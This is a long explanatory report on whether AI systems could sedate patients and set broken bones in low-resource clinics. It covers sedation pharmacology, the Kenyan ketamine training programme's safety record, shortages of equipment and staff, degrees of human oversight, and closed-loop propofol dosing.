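# AI systems that set fractures and give sedatives in low-resource clinics, and the assurance they would need

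## What the machine would have to do, and where

An autonomous fracture-care system would examine a person with a broken bone, decide whether the bone needs setting, sedate the patient, set the bone, and monitor the patient until the sedative wears off. In a large hospital, an emergency doctor or orthopaedic surgeon usually shares this work with a nurse and a second clinician who manages the sedation. Many clinics in poor and rural areas have no such specialists. A nurse or a clinical officer (a non-physician clinician who diagnoses and treats patients independently, common in African health systems) runs them. These clinics may lack oxygen and steady electricity, and the nearest hospital can be hours away. A machine could do a great deal of good there, but its mistakes would also be hardest to correct.

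Nobody appears to have deployed a machine that does the whole job, or even one that both sedates a patient and sets a bone. Whether anyone should depends on what the job involves, which is easiest to see by following one patient.

### One patient with a broken wrist

An adult who weighs 60 kg has fallen and broken a wrist. The fracture is displaced, meaning that the broken ends have moved out of line. The patient has recently eaten, and the clinic is three hours from a hospital. The work runs in this order:

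1. Assess the patient. The clinician checks the pulse, feeling and movement in the hand, looks for a wound over the break, and asks about illnesses, medicines, allergies, earlier sedation and the last meal. The mouth, neck and chest need a look too, because a small jaw, a short neck or severe obesity makes it harder to help someone breathe.
2. Take an X-ray, if the clinic has a working machine.
3. Decide. Some fractures heal well enough as they lie, some need an operation, and some need setting. The clinician also has to choose between treating here and sending the patient on, and between sedation and an injection of local anaesthetic into the wrist.
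4. Obtain consent, in a language the patient understands, with the risks and the alternatives.
5. Sedate. Procedural sedation means giving drugs so that a patient tolerates a painful procedure, ideally while still breathing unaided.
6. Pull the bone straight. In a closed reduction the clinician pulls on the hand to draw the broken ends apart, then presses them into line through the skin, without cutting.
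7. Apply a cast, and check the position and the circulation again.
8. Watch the recovery until the patient is alert, with normal vital signs and no further risk of a blocked airway or weak breathing.
9. Send the patient home with a responsible adult and clear instructions, or refer them to the hospital.

The order of assessment and sedation matters more for a machine than it might for a person. Once sedated, the patient cannot mention that two fingers have gone numb or say they would rather travel to the hospital, and anything the assessment missed will probably go unnoticed until they wake.

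*Unscheduled Procedural Sedation Multidisciplinary Delphi Consensus Guidelines, Part 2* (Green, Roback and colleagues, 2026) advises against delaying an urgent procedure because of fasting times alone. The concern with a recent meal is aspiration, in which a sedated patient vomits and breathes the vomit into the lungs. In the largest study the guideline cites, of 139,140 sedations in children, aspiration occurred in 0.97 per 10,000 of those who had followed the fasting rules and 0.79 per 10,000 of those who had not. These rates are reassuring, but they come from children, and aspiration would be more dangerous for an adult in a clinic without a suction device. For patients with real risk factors for aspiration, the guideline recommends an anaesthetist, or ketamine if none is available.

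### Why sedation deepens

Sedation has no fixed settings. The usual scale has four levels, which Ipas' *Continuum of depth of sedation* reprints from the American Society of Anesthesiologists:

| Level | Response | Airway | Breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sedation | Normal response to speech | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Moderate sedation | Purposeful response to speech or touch | Needs no help | Adequate |
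| Deep sedation | Purposeful response to repeated or painful stimulation | May need help | May be inadequate |
| General anaesthesia | None, even to pain | Often needs help | Often inadequate |

A patient can move down this table into deeper sedation for several reasons. People respond differently, so a dose that leaves one 60 kg adult drowsy may leave another unresponsive. Drugs take time to reach their full effect, so a second dose given too soon can add to a first that is still taking hold. Pain also counteracts the sedative, helping to keep the patient awake and breathing while the clinician pulls on the wrist. Once the bone is in place, the pain drops but the drug is still active. This fits the pattern that Green and colleagues report, in which most airway and breathing problems occur as sedation begins and just after the painful part ends. The American Society of Anesthesiologists warns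 of a "significant risk" that deep sedation becomes general anaesthesia, and is concerned that staff without anaesthesia training may not recognise the two as parts of one continuum.

Anyone who aims for one level of sedation must therefore be able to rescue a patient from the next deeper level. Rescue means restoring breathing or circulation by hand, such as by lifting the jaw to open the airway or squeezing air into the lungs with a bag and mask. The society's definition requires a practitioner proficient in airway management and advanced life support. This is a demanding standard for a machine. A pump that stops the drug when breathing falters is useful, but that does not rescue the patient, because the drug already in the blood keeps working.

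The scale sorts patients by how they respond, but Green and colleagues regard responsiveness as a crude guide to safety and would rather monitor breathing directly. They prefer capnography, the measurement of exhaled carbon dioxide, which shows a stop in breathing before blood oxygen falls. A pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen with light, reacts later, and later still if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Capnography would suit a machine rather well because it gives a number with every breath, whereas software would struggle to judge whether a flinch was purposeful (the scale does not count a reflex withdrawal from pain as purposeful). The guideline lists automated prediction of weak breathing as a goal for future research, not as a recommendation.

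### Three choices of drug

Ketamine works differently from the other sedatives and is not in the table. It produces dissociative sedation, a trance in which the patient feels no pain and does not respond, but almost always keeps breathing and keeps the reflexes that protect the airway. The trance appears at a threshold dose, which Green and colleagues put at 1 to 1.5 mg per kilogram into a vein for an adult, or 60 to 90 mg for this patient. About 12 to 18 mg would only dull the pain, and about 36 to 42 mg would cause hallucinations without the trance, so a half-dose is not a safe compromise. Above the threshold, more ketamine does not deepen the sedation. The main danger is laryngospasm, a sudden clamping of the vocal cords that blocks the airway. Vomiting also occurs, and some adults wake up agitated.

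Hospitals like propofol because it acts and wears off quickly. It does not relieve pain, so many clinicians give an opioid first. Its main danger is that a patient can go from drowsy to unresponsive and not breathing within moments, and the drug has no antidote.

Midazolam with an opioid such as fentanyl is an older combination that takes effect slowly and unpredictably. The clinician may start pulling while the patient still feels pain, or give more and find ten minutes later that the patient's breathing has become weak. Both drugs have antidotes, flumazenil for midazolam and naloxone for the opioid, which could help in a remote clinic. Green and colleagues consider the combination well suited to mildly painful procedures but prefer ketamine, or propofol with fentanyl, for manipulating bones.

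Ketamine is the natural choice for this patient. It preserves breathing, it is a better option than the alternatives for someone with a full stomach, and it can be injected into muscle if nobody can find a vein.

### The clinic

Setting fractures is routine work. The World Bank's Disease Control Priorities project lists fracture reduction among 44 essential surgical procedures, according to *A call for inclusion of arthroplasty as essential surgery*, and low- and middle-income countries have a disproportionate share of the world's injuries. People to do this work are scarce. *The Global Anesthesia Workforce Survey* (2024), by the World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists, found 8.8 anaesthesia providers per 100,000 people worldwide, including 6.6 physicians. Seventy-six countries had fewer than 5 physician providers per 100,000, and the density of physician providers did not rise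 in the African region.

Some African countries have far fewer anaesthesiologists and surgeons per person than the world average. *Anesthesia Services in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* cites a survey of East Africa that found from 0.02 anaesthesiologists per 100,000 people in Burundi to 0.39 in Kenya. *Anaesthetic practices at Gulu Regional Referral Hospital in Northern Uganda* reports that Uganda had 119 physician anaesthesia providers, 47 of them specialists. Another 430 nurses and other non-physicians with a diploma made up most of the country's anaesthesia workforce. *Medical specialists in LMICs* gives 1.4 surgeons per 100,000 people in Nigeria, 0.9 in Uganda, 0.6 in Ethiopia and 0.3 in Tanzania, but these figures include surgeons of every kind, and only a fraction are orthopaedic surgeons.

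The international target is 20 surgeons, anaesthesiologists and obstetricians per 100,000 people by 2030. The *Systematic review of the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery indicators* reports that about half of the 167 countries with figures meet it, but also that most of the modelled estimates in this field rest on opaque data and methods. A companion target is for people to be able to reach essential surgery within two hours, which the patient with the broken wrist, three hours away, cannot do. The University of Birmingham's *Millions denied life-saving surgery as global targets missed* reports that only 26% of low- and middle-income countries are on track to meet this second target.

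Equipment is a separate shortage, and a machine would not cure it. Green and colleagues insist on oxygen, suction, monitors, resuscitation drugs and airway equipment wherever anyone gives procedural sedation. The Lancet Global Health Commission on Medical Oxygen Security's *Estimating the global unmet need for medical oxygen* (2025) gives these figures for low- and middle-income countries:

| | Primary care facilities | General hospitals | Tertiary hospitals |
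|---|---|---|---|
| Have oxygen | 12% | 58% | 86% |
| Have pulse oximeters | 10% | 54% | 83% |
| Short of oxygen on a given day | 93% | 45% | 25% |

So most primary care facilities could not currently meet the guideline, whether a person or a machine gave the sedative. Even general hospitals that have oximeters use them on only 19% of unwell patients, and the commission wants the devices made more accurate for people with darker skin. A nurse who doubts the reading can look at the patient's chest and lips, but software that takes the reading as its main input would need some other check.

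The machine would also have to cope with poor electricity supplies. Vinci, Kwong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* that facilities with unreliable or no power serve nearly a billion people, and that only half the hospitals in sub-Saharan Africa have a reliable supply. The 93 Nigerian facilities they measured had about two outages a day, with a median length of six minutes, and their voltage was within 10% of its proper value only 27% of the time. If outages were spread evenly through the day and night, one would begin during roughly one in every 23 half-hour sedations. A battery can cover a six-minute outage, but bad voltage is a worse problem because it ruins equipment, including expensive X-ray machines. Reliable counts of working X-ray machines in small clinics are hard to find, but Vinci and colleagues cite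 an estimate that 40 to 70% of medical devices in low- and middle-income countries are broken, unused or unfit for purpose. A system that cannot work without an X-ray would therefore be useless in some of the places that need it, and a robot arm would be another device to maintain.

### Who has the final say

"Autonomous" is a loose word, so it helps to ask who has decision authority, the final say over a particular act. This authority has four degrees, and the ketamine injection illustrates all of them.

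If the machine advises, its screen shows 60 mg and the clinical officer decides whether to inject it. If it acts after approval, a pump injects the 60 mg when the officer presses a button. If it acts under watch, the pump injects by itself and tops up the dose if the patient stirs, while the officer stands by, able to stop it. If it acts alone, nobody in the room has the authority, or perhaps the skill, to overrule it, and the officer may be delivering a baby next door. The same four levels apply to the pull on the wrist. A robot could show the officer where to press, wait for permission before it pulls, pull while the officer holds a stop switch, or pull unattended.

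Having the officer watch the pump instead of approving each dose is a bigger change than it sounds, because the pump would keep giving sedative if the officer left the room for two minutes. A pump that needs approval would give nothing in that time.

One system can also have different degrees of authority at different steps. It might advise on the X-ray, dose the ketamine after approval and leave the pull entirely to the officer. Even with complete control of the syringe, it could not rescue a patient on its own in a clinic where only the officer can hold a mask to the patient's face.

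### What exists so far

*Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), a British study by the National Engineering Policy Centre, concluded that no system in healthcare was yet making informed decisions on its own in a complex environment. The Royal Academy of Engineering had interviewed experts for the study in 2021. Diagnostic programs offered advice for a clinician to confirm, and surgeons controlled surgical robots from a console. The centre wanted any future autonomous system to stay inside a "safety envelope", with human oversight at the critical points.

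That statement is now historical, but surgical robotics had not moved far from it when Pierre Dupont, a Harvard professor of surgery who works on medical robots, was interviewed for the Harvard Gazette's *Dr. Robot will see you now?*. He said most surgical robots still act as extensions of the surgeon's hand. The exception closest to fracture care is the robot that mills a cavity in bone for an artificial joint. It cuts by itself, but a clinician has planned the cut beforehand on a three-dimensional model, so it acts after approval. Dupont attributes its success to a well-defined problem, with known dimensions and nothing moving. A broken wrist under swollen skin, with muscles pulling the fragments back out of place, meets those conditions far less well. He also thinks a learning robot must recognise when it can't handle a situation, which he describes as a research topic.

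American regulators once approved a machine called SEDASYS that dosed propofol for sedation. Proposals for poor countries have mostly left out both sedation and setting fractures. Kong and Liu, in *How autonomous mobile clinics can transform healthcare in least developed countries*, imagine self-driving vehicles with an "AI doctor" that screens, tests, diagnoses and prescribes. Their worked example is dengue fever, treated with acetaminophen and sponge baths, and anything outside the expected list goes to telemedicine or a human clinician. Sedation leaves less time to catch a mistake than a wrong acetaminophen prescription usually does, because a patient who stops breathing has only minutes.

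### Assurance and average accuracy

Anyone giving a machine authority over that patient would first want assurance, which means justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use must include operating limits that specify which patients, injuries, drugs, equipment and staff are covered. For the broken wrist, the system might be limited to adults with a closed wrist fracture and normal feeling in the hand, with ketamine as the only drug, oxygen and a bag and mask in the room, and a person present who has practised with them.

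Average accuracy gives much weaker assurance. In the large study of children that Green and colleagues cite, major complications occurred in 4.61 per 10,000 of the healthier patients. A machine ten times as dangerous would still treat more than 99.5% of them without a major complication, so a high average can hide a large increase in risk. An average also counts all errors equally, so a dose that leaves the patient in pain counts the same as one that stops their breathing. And a score from a city hospital with piped oxygen and steady voltage does not show how the machine would perform in a clinic where the oxygen cylinder is empty and the power fails twice a day. Someone has to argue, with evidence, that the machine is safe enough there too, and engineers call that argument a safety case.

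## Sedation and fracture care by non-specialists today

Non-specialists already set bones in poor and rural areas, sometimes with ketamine and often with no sedation. Whether an AI system is safe enough to use there depends partly on how their patients fare without it.

### Holding patients down

*Ketamine for sedation in acutely painful procedures in Kenya* (Guha, Suarez and colleagues, 2019) reports that "hold still", in which staff forcibly hold a patient down during a painful procedure, remains common in Kenya and other low-resource settings.

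*An innovative safe anesthesia and analgesia package for emergency pediatric procedures* (Schwartz, Fredricks and colleagues, 2016) gives some idea of how often children go without pain relief. The researchers asked 18 Kenyan clinicians, all trained to use ketamine, what they would have done without it in 80 procedures they had carried out. In 26 cases they would have gone ahead with no pain relief. In another 26 they would have tried something else, mostly diazepam (a sedative that does not relieve pain), ordinary painkillers such as paracetamol, or both. They would have waited for an anaesthetist in 15 cases and tried to refer the child in 13. The clinicians all liked the ketamine programme, so they may have made the alternative sound a little worse than it was, but their answers fit what Guha and colleagues describe.

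Restraint without sedation probably also leads to worse bone-setting, because a patient in pain tenses the muscles around the break, and those muscles pull against the clinician. But it avoids the risk that a sedative will suppress the patient's breathing. Restraint would therefore score better than sedation by a trained nurse or a machine if breathing were the only measure, so a fair comparison also has to count pain and failed attempts to straighten the bone.

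### A five-day course in ketamine

The most useful human baseline for sedation comes from ESM-Ketamine ("Every Second Matters for Emergency and Essential Surgery – Ketamine"), a programme in Kenya that Massachusetts General Hospital and Maseno University's medical school started in December 2013. It trains clinicians who are not anaesthetists to give ketamine when no anaesthetist is available.

*A Safe-Anesthesia Innovation for Emergency and Life-Improving Surgeries* (Burke, Manglani and colleagues, 2015) describes the pilot. Fifteen people from three hospitals (six nurses, six clinical officers, two doctors and a nurse's aide) took a five-day course. They learned how ketamine works, how to monitor a patient, and how to position the head, suction the mouth and ventilate with a bag and mask. The course emphasized a two-person bag-and-mask technique in case of laryngospasm, but did not cover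 breathing tubes or other advanced airway equipment. Trainees spent most of the week giving ketamine under supervision in the operating theatre.

Each hospital also received wall charts, pocket checklists and a $150 kit with a pulse oximeter, bag-masks for adults and newborns, a suction bulb, ketamine and syringes. Under the protocol, the provider starts oxygen, injects 2 mg of ketamine per kilogram into a vein over 30 to 60 seconds, and gives another 1 to 2 mg per kilogram every 10 to 15 minutes if the operation continues. The 60 kg patient with the broken wrist would start with 120 mg, a third more than the top of the range that Green and colleagues give for adults. Schwartz and colleagues argue that a single starting dose leaves less room for error. A protocol this simple would be easy to program into a pump.

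Hospital directors were more cautious than the trainers, and allowed only five of the 15 trainees to use the protocol on their own patients.

The programme also ran in better-equipped places than the clinic three hours from a hospital. *Feasibility of a Ketamine Anesthesia Package* (Masaki, Makin and colleagues, 2019) reports that participating hospitals needed a working operating theatre, a continuous oxygen supply and doctors who could perform emergency surgery. The ketamine provider only gave the drug and watched the patient while somebody else operated. In a small clinic, one clinical officer might have to watch the patient's breathing while pulling on the wrist. The Kenyan results therefore don't show how well the programme would work in the places that most lack staff.

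### What the programme recorded

Several papers report on the programme, but many of the same patients appear in more than one, so adding up the papers' totals would count those patients more than once. *Safety and Feasibility of a Ketamine Package* (2017), by Burke, Suarez and colleagues, is the broadest. It analyses 1,216 consecutive operations in 15 facilities between November 2013 and September 2017. Co-author Daniel Sessler, an anaesthesia researcher at the Cleveland Clinic, summarises the results in *Anesthetizing with Ketamine Can Make a Life-or-Death Difference*. He reports that no patient died from ketamine and that 13% had hallucinations or agitation, which staff treated with a mild sedative.

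Masaki and colleagues studied 530 obstetric and gynaecological operations in 12 hospitals over the same years. *A ketamine package for use in emergency cesarean delivery* (Burke, Mantena and colleagues, 2021) continued to September 2021 but included only emergency caesareans (401 in nine hospitals). Schwartz and colleagues reported 90 procedures in 77 children, including 53 procedures already reported in the pilot. The children's series is the closest to fracture care because 29 of the procedures were orthopaedic reductions, 27 of them closed.

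All these papers call a desaturation brief if blood oxygen fell below 92% for less than 30 seconds, and prolonged if it lasted longer.

| Series | Procedures | Brief desaturation | Prolonged desaturation | Hallucinations or agitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Burke and colleagues (2015) | 193 | 8.6% | None | 12.1% |
| Children, Schwartz and colleagues | 90 | 2.2% | None | 10% |
| Women's operations, Masaki and colleagues | 530 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 21.3% |
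| Caesareans, Burke and colleagues (2021) | 401 | 8.2% | None | 3.2% |

The 0.4% refers to two women, both of whom recovered. One desaturated after a provider injected the ketamine too fast at the start of an operation on an ovary. The other was bleeding heavily during a caesarean, and staff could not feel a pulse at her wrist or ankle. Masaki and colleagues reasonably call hers only a potential desaturation, because an oximeter needs a pulse to take a reading.

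Caesareans require more ketamine and take longer than setting a fracture. The mothers received 371 mg on average, over operations lasting 55 minutes. The 28 closed reductions in the pilot took a median of 20 minutes and a median dose of 2 mg per kilogram, which is the opening injection alone. Trained staff also began to use ketamine for procedures too minor to justify calling an anaesthetist. The programme counted 512 such patients in 11 facilities, 56 of them with fractures to reduce. Oxygen saturation fell briefly in 4.3% of patients and for a prolonged period in two. The lowest reading was 85%, and everyone recovered. These figures are probably the best guide to what would happen with the broken wrist, though only about a tenth of the patients were having fractures reduced.

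### Mistakes in the pilot

After the 72nd operation in the pilot, researchers asked the providers about the patients whose oxygen had dropped. None of them had been on oxygen when the ketamine was injected. Very few of the patients up to then had received oxygen beforehand, and providers had also been injecting the ketamine faster than the protocol allowed. The team called an emergency meeting and went through the checklist again. Brief desaturations fell from 12 in the first 72 operations to four in the next 121. The last two happened when a power failure stopped the oxygen concentrator at almost the same moment the provider gave the ketamine.

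The providers had the checklist and the training but still left out the first step until somebody looked at the records. This is perhaps the best argument in the programme's papers for some automation. A pump could be built to start only when it detected oxygen flowing, and to give every injection over a full 30 seconds. It would have helped less with the pilot's other serious mistake, in which a woman received 2,000 mg of ketamine during a sterilisation because of a labelling error. She slept for six hours after the operation and recovered fully, but with a less forgiving drug she might have died. A pump filled from a wrongly labelled syringe would have given the same overdose.

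### What the numbers can support

These papers are case series, which report on patients who all had the same treatment, with no comparison group. They establish that nurses and clinical officers can give ketamine for a wide range of operations after a short course, in hospitals with oxygen and under close supervision. They also show roughly how often the common problems occur. The two desaturations in 90 children are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 8%. Hallucinations and agitation occurred in 3.2% of women in one series and 21.3% in another from the same programme, and both series counted only cases that staff treated with diazepam. Differences in the operations might explain part of that gap, but some of it probably comes from how people filled in the forms.

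Deaths from ketamine are too rare to measure in series of this size, and a few hundred operations without one would not be surprising even if the risk were far higher than a good hospital would accept. There is also little evidence on how well the trainees handle an emergency. None of the 401 mothers needed ventilation with a bag and mask, so nobody had to use the most important skill in the course. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that it would take a very large series to find out how well providers would use it. The 54 providers averaged about seven caesareans each over nearly eight years, and half the operations took place at one hospital. The 2021 paper raises the concern that skills might fade, but reports that providers kept in practice on other kinds of surgery.

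Without a comparison group, it's also difficult to say what ketamine caused. Of 435 babies in the caesarean series, 33 did not survive to leave hospital. Many were already dead or in serious trouble before the operation, and the overall survival rate was slightly better than in a large study of hospital births in Kenya and Uganda. A large effect of ketamine is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Three of the 530 women died from causes that Masaki and colleagues judged unrelated to ketamine: two of advanced cervical cancer, and one six hours after surgery for a ruptured uterus. Their judgement is plausible, but they were running the programme. Sessler writes that all the patients in the larger series "recovered from surgery", which is hard to reconcile with the third death, since the two papers cover the same programme and years.

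Harm can also go unrecorded. In the pilot, the clinician who gave the ketamine also filled in the form, and seven of the 193 forms, four of them for closed reductions, had no oxygen reading. The programme did more than most to check its records, with unannounced monthly visits to compare the forms with hospital notes and, for the caesareans, a separate search of death audits. But it reached only 294 of the 401 mothers afterwards. Masaki and colleagues also acknowledge that the monitoring may have improved care, so a later version without the auditors might do worse.

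*Ketamine for prehospital trauma analgesia in a low-resource rural trauma system* (Losvik, Murad and colleagues, 2015) studied 713 injured adults who received ketamine from paramedics in an older programme in Iraq. The paramedics had taken three 150-hour courses in trauma care, and they started with a tenth of the Kenyan dose, enough to dull pain but not to cause a trance. Patients' vital signs generally improved on the way to hospital. But the registry existed mainly to track deaths, and it did not record doses or collect side effects systematically, so it can't provide a complication rate.

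### Sedation in well-equipped hospitals

The same drug has a similar record in richer places, where more people and equipment are available. *Intravenous Sedation and Analgesia in a Pediatric Emergency Department* (Carvalho, Guerra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 615 children sedated at a hospital near Lisbon, 223 of them for fracture reductions. Almost all received ketamine with midazolam. Blood oxygen fell below 92% in 2% of the children, another 1% stopped breathing or breathed too slowly, and 1.5% vomited. There were no serious complications.

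Doctors reported these events themselves, and Carvalho and colleagues suspect that some minor ones went unrecorded. They cite a larger study that followed 6,395 children during treatment and found more problems, with low oxygen in 5.6% and vomiting in 5.2%, although no child needed a breathing tube. The Kenyan rates of brief desaturation, from 2.2% to 8.6%, are roughly similar. But the patients, doses and operations were all different, so the similar rates don't show that someone with five days of training is as good as a specialist. Midazolam may also have added to the breathing problems in Lisbon.

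In the Lisbon study, 24 respiratory problems occurred, about one for every 26 children, and all of them resolved when staff repositioned the child and gave oxygen. These measures are simple, but somebody has to be there to carry them out. A paediatric intensive-care specialist usually gave the sedation. Complications were no more common when general paediatricians or trainees gave it, although only 42 children had any complication, too few to detect a modest difference. All the doctors had taken a course in advanced life support for children.

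### A full stomach

Injured patients often arrive soon after a meal, and waiting does not reliably empty the stomach, because pain, fear and opioids all slow it. Aspiration is still rare, at about one in 10,000 in the large study of children that Green and colleagues cite. Vomiting was hundreds of times more common in the 6,395 children, so most children who vomit evidently protect their lungs.

The Kenyan papers provide limited evidence about aspiration. None of the 401 mothers who had emergency caesareans had a prolonged desaturation, even though late pregnancy and labour make aspiration more likely. But the programme did not list vomiting or aspiration among the events it counted, so it could have missed a mild case. At a rate of one in 10,000, a series of that size would probably contain no cases anyway.

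The only suction device in the Kenyan kit is a hand-squeezed bulb, which needs no electricity but clears far less than a powered pump. If a patient vomits, someone also has to turn the patient's head and squeeze the bulb.

### Who sets the bones

The ketamine papers record whether the patient's oxygen fell, but they contain almost no data on whether the wrist healed straight or the patient could grip a hoe three months later. A machine that also set the bone would need a second baseline for fracture outcomes, and the evidence for that baseline is much weaker.

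In district hospitals, the person setting the fracture is often a clinical officer. Some countries have made this a specialised job. Malawi, for example, has trained orthopaedic clinical officers since the 1980s to set fractures, apply casts and traction, and refer cases that need an operation. This shows that a health system can assign routine fracture care to people who are not surgeons. It does not show how often their patients' fractures heal in a crooked position (malunion). Without long-term follow-up of those patients, nobody can say how often a machine would have to succeed to match the officers.

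Many people never reach either kind of clinician and instead go to a traditional bonesetter, who usually learned the trade from relatives and may be closer, cheaper and more trusted than the hospital. Bonesetters pull and press on the limb, then bind it with wood or bamboo splints. Simple fractures often heal well this way. The worst complication comes from binding the limb too tightly. An injured limb swells for days, and if the splint leaves no room, the pressure cuts off the blood supply and the tissue dies. A surgeon may then have to amputate an arm that had only a closed fracture. Bonesetters also lack sterile equipment and antibiotics for open fractures, so infection is another danger.

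Hospital doctors have described many such cases, along with malunions and bones that never joined. These reports show that the harm is real, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs. Suppose a bonesetter treats 200 people a year and ten of them end up in hospital, two with gangrene. The gangrene rate is 20% among the patients who reach the hospital but only 1% among everyone the bonesetter treated. A developer who used the hospital's figure as the human baseline would greatly overstate how well an AI system compares. A fair comparison would require following everyone the bonesetter or clinical officer treated, including those who went home satisfied, and X-raying their bones.

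A plaster cast can cut off the blood supply to a swollen limb and cause gangrene, just as a bamboo splint can, often after the patient has gone home. Even if a robot set a wrist perfectly, the patient could still lose the hand if they were sent home, three hours away, with no way to have the cast split that night.

### The dispute over brief training

Anaesthetists who object to short courses worry most about the rare emergency. Ketamine goes well nearly every time, so a provider can gain confidence over dozens of cases without meeting one that needs real skill. Boyd and Smith (2016) argue in *The Bare Minimum* that pulse oximetry should be the minimum in any hospital, even a rural one that gives only ketamine. They point out that ketamine can still weaken breathing or block the airway, especially when combined with a benzodiazepine sedative such as midazolam or diazepam. (Both had volunteered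 for Lifebox, a charity that distributes oximeters.) The Kenyan kit includes an oximeter, so the programme meets their minimum. But its standard treatment for agitation is diazepam, and a fifth of the women in the series by Masaki and colleagues received it with ketamine.

Some of the disagreement is about what a standard is for. Boyd and Smith accept that guidelines which poor hospitals cannot meet may do more harm than good. Pinto, Coonan and colleagues (2018), in an exchange of letters about the international standards for safe anaesthesia, also insist that goals and standards differ. Others fear that a temporary measure will become permanent, and that a government with a five-day course will see less reason to pay for a proper one. Kenya does have a proper course, at the Kenya Medical Training College, where nurses and clinical officers can train as anaesthetists, according to The Star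 (2022), a Kenyan newspaper.

The programme replies that its package is for emergencies and for places where no anaesthetist is available, and was never meant to replace anaesthetists. Elrha, which funds humanitarian research, says in its summary *Every Second Matters–Ketamine Humanitarian Crisis* that training anaesthetists must remain a high priority. Sessler adds that training enough of them will take decades and that patients are dying in the meantime. He considers the risks of ketamine trivial compared with the risks of going without necessary surgery, and wants anaesthesia societies to improve the course and perhaps certify its graduates.

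This reply is strong for a woman in obstructed labour but weaker for the programme's borderline cases. Masaki and colleagues report that 20 women refused surgery because they could not pay the anaesthetist, and agreed once staff offered ketamine from a trained provider instead. The condition "no anaesthetist available" had come to include cases where the patient could not afford one, which Masaki and colleagues call a potential "slippery slope".

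A displaced wrist fracture can leave someone with a weak and painful hand for life, but it seldom kills, and the patient can often travel to a hospital or have the wrist numbed with local anaesthetic. Sessler's comparison between ketamine and almost certain death therefore does not apply to most of the patients a fracture-setting machine would treat.

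## How a machine doses a sedative, and what the trials found

The Kenyan ketamine protocol sets each patient's dose by weight and repeats it at fixed intervals. Engineers have also built machines that measure how a patient responds and adjust the dose. Most of these give propofol, and researchers have tested them mostly in operating theatres. Whether the results would apply to a patient with a broken wrist depends a good deal on what happens to a drug between the syringe and the brain.

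### From the syringe to the brain

An injected sedative mixes into the blood, which carries it to the brain, where it acts, and also into muscle and fat. The liver meanwhile breaks it down. Pharmacologists describe all this with a compartment model, which treats the body as a few tanks with drug flowing between them. *A Review of Modern Control Strategies for Clinical Evaluation of Propofol Anesthesia* describes four tanks: blood, muscle, fat and brain. Two are enough to show the main difficulty, which is delay:

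change in C per minute = R/V − k × C

change in Cₑ per minute = kₑ₀ × (C − Cₑ)

C is the concentration of the drug in the blood, and Cₑ is its concentration at the effect site, the part of the brain where it acts. R is the rate at which the pump delivers the drug, V is the volume the drug first spreads through, and k is the rate at which it leaves the blood. kₑ₀ sets how quickly the concentration in the brain approaches the concentration in the blood. The second equation shows that the brain concentration keeps rising as long as the blood concentration is higher, even if the pump has stopped.

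Suppose the 60 kg patient receives 60 mg of propofol all at once, and that V is 15 litres, k is 0.25 per minute and kₑ₀ is 0.5 per minute. (These are round numbers for illustration, and nobody should dose a patient with them.) The concentrations, in milligrams per litre, would be:

| Minutes after injection | Blood | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
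| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The brain concentration peaks almost three minutes after the injection. Giving another 60 mg after one minute because the patient is still awake will nearly double the peak, to 3.9 mg per litre.

The last step is from concentration to effect, which usually follows an S-shaped curve:

E = Cₑ^γ / (EC₅₀^γ + Cₑ^γ)

E is the effect as a fraction of the maximum, EC₅₀ is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, and γ (gamma) sets how steep the curve is. If EC₅₀ is 3 mg per litre and γ is 3, then doubling the brain concentration from 2 to 4 mg per litre triples the effect, from 23% to 70% of the maximum.

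EC₅₀ varies widely between patients, and nobody has found a good way to predict it. *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* (Absalom and Schnider, 2025) cites a study in which patients needed between 2 and 6 mg of propofol per litre for adequate anaesthesia. In records of more than 4,500 operations, Schnider and other colleagues found that patient characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the concentrations that anaesthetists had settled on. When volunteers received propofol twice, a week apart, the way their bodies handled it differed about as much between the two occasions as between people. Absalom and Schnider conclude that more elaborate models are unlikely to help much, and that it would be better to improve how anaesthetists measure the effect and adjust the dose.

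### Fixed doses, models and feedback

A fixed protocol, like the Kenyan one, needs only the patient's weight and a clock, so it doesn't depend on a sensor. But it makes no allowance for a patient who needs half as much sedative as another.

In target-controlled infusion, the anaesthetist chooses a target concentration and the pump uses a compartment model to calculate the rate. In the two-tank model above, a target of 2 mg per litre in the blood requires 30 mg at once to bring the 15 litres to that concentration, then 7.5 mg per minute to replace the drug that leaves. The pump measures nothing in the patient, so if the target is wrong for this person, somebody has to notice and change it. Absalom and Schnider report that anaesthetists in the UK use these pumps for about 70% of anaesthetics given entirely into a vein.

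Closed-loop dosing adds a measurement. The usual one is the bispectral index (BIS), a score that a monitor calculates from the brain waves it picks up through electrodes on the forehead. It runs from 0, for no detectable activity, to 100, for fully awake, and anaesthetists commonly aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. The controller compares the score with a target and corrects the drug rate. Many systems use a rule from industry called proportional-integral-derivative control:

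R = R₀ + a × e + b × S + c × D

R₀ is a starting rate, e is the current BIS minus the target, S is the sum of past values of e, and D is how fast the BIS is changing. The constants a, b and c set how strongly the controller reacts to e, S and D.

In this example, the target BIS is 50, the starting rate is 7.5 mg per minute, and the constants are 0.1 for the current error, 0.02 for the sum of past errors and 0.2 for the BIS's rate of change. If the BIS is 62 and rising by 2 points a minute, and the past errors add up to 20 point-minutes, the new rate is 7.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 9.5 mg per minute. If the BIS later drops to 40 and is falling by 5 points a minute, with past errors of 5 point-minutes, the rate becomes 7.5 − 1.0 + 0.1 − 1.0 = 5.6 mg per minute.

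The best-known Indian system, CLADS (closed-loop anaesthesia delivery system), works in roughly this way. According to *Performance Analysis of Hermetic Closed-loop Anesthesia Delivery System*, a trial registration from Sir Ganga Ram Hospital in Delhi, CLADS reads the BIS every five seconds and, once the patient is under, changes the propofol rate every 30 seconds. It compares the average of the first three readings in each half-minute with the average of the last three, and gives more propofol if the score has risen. The original was a desktop computer wired to a pump and a monitor, but an Indian company now makes it as a single compact unit, which would suit a small clinic better.

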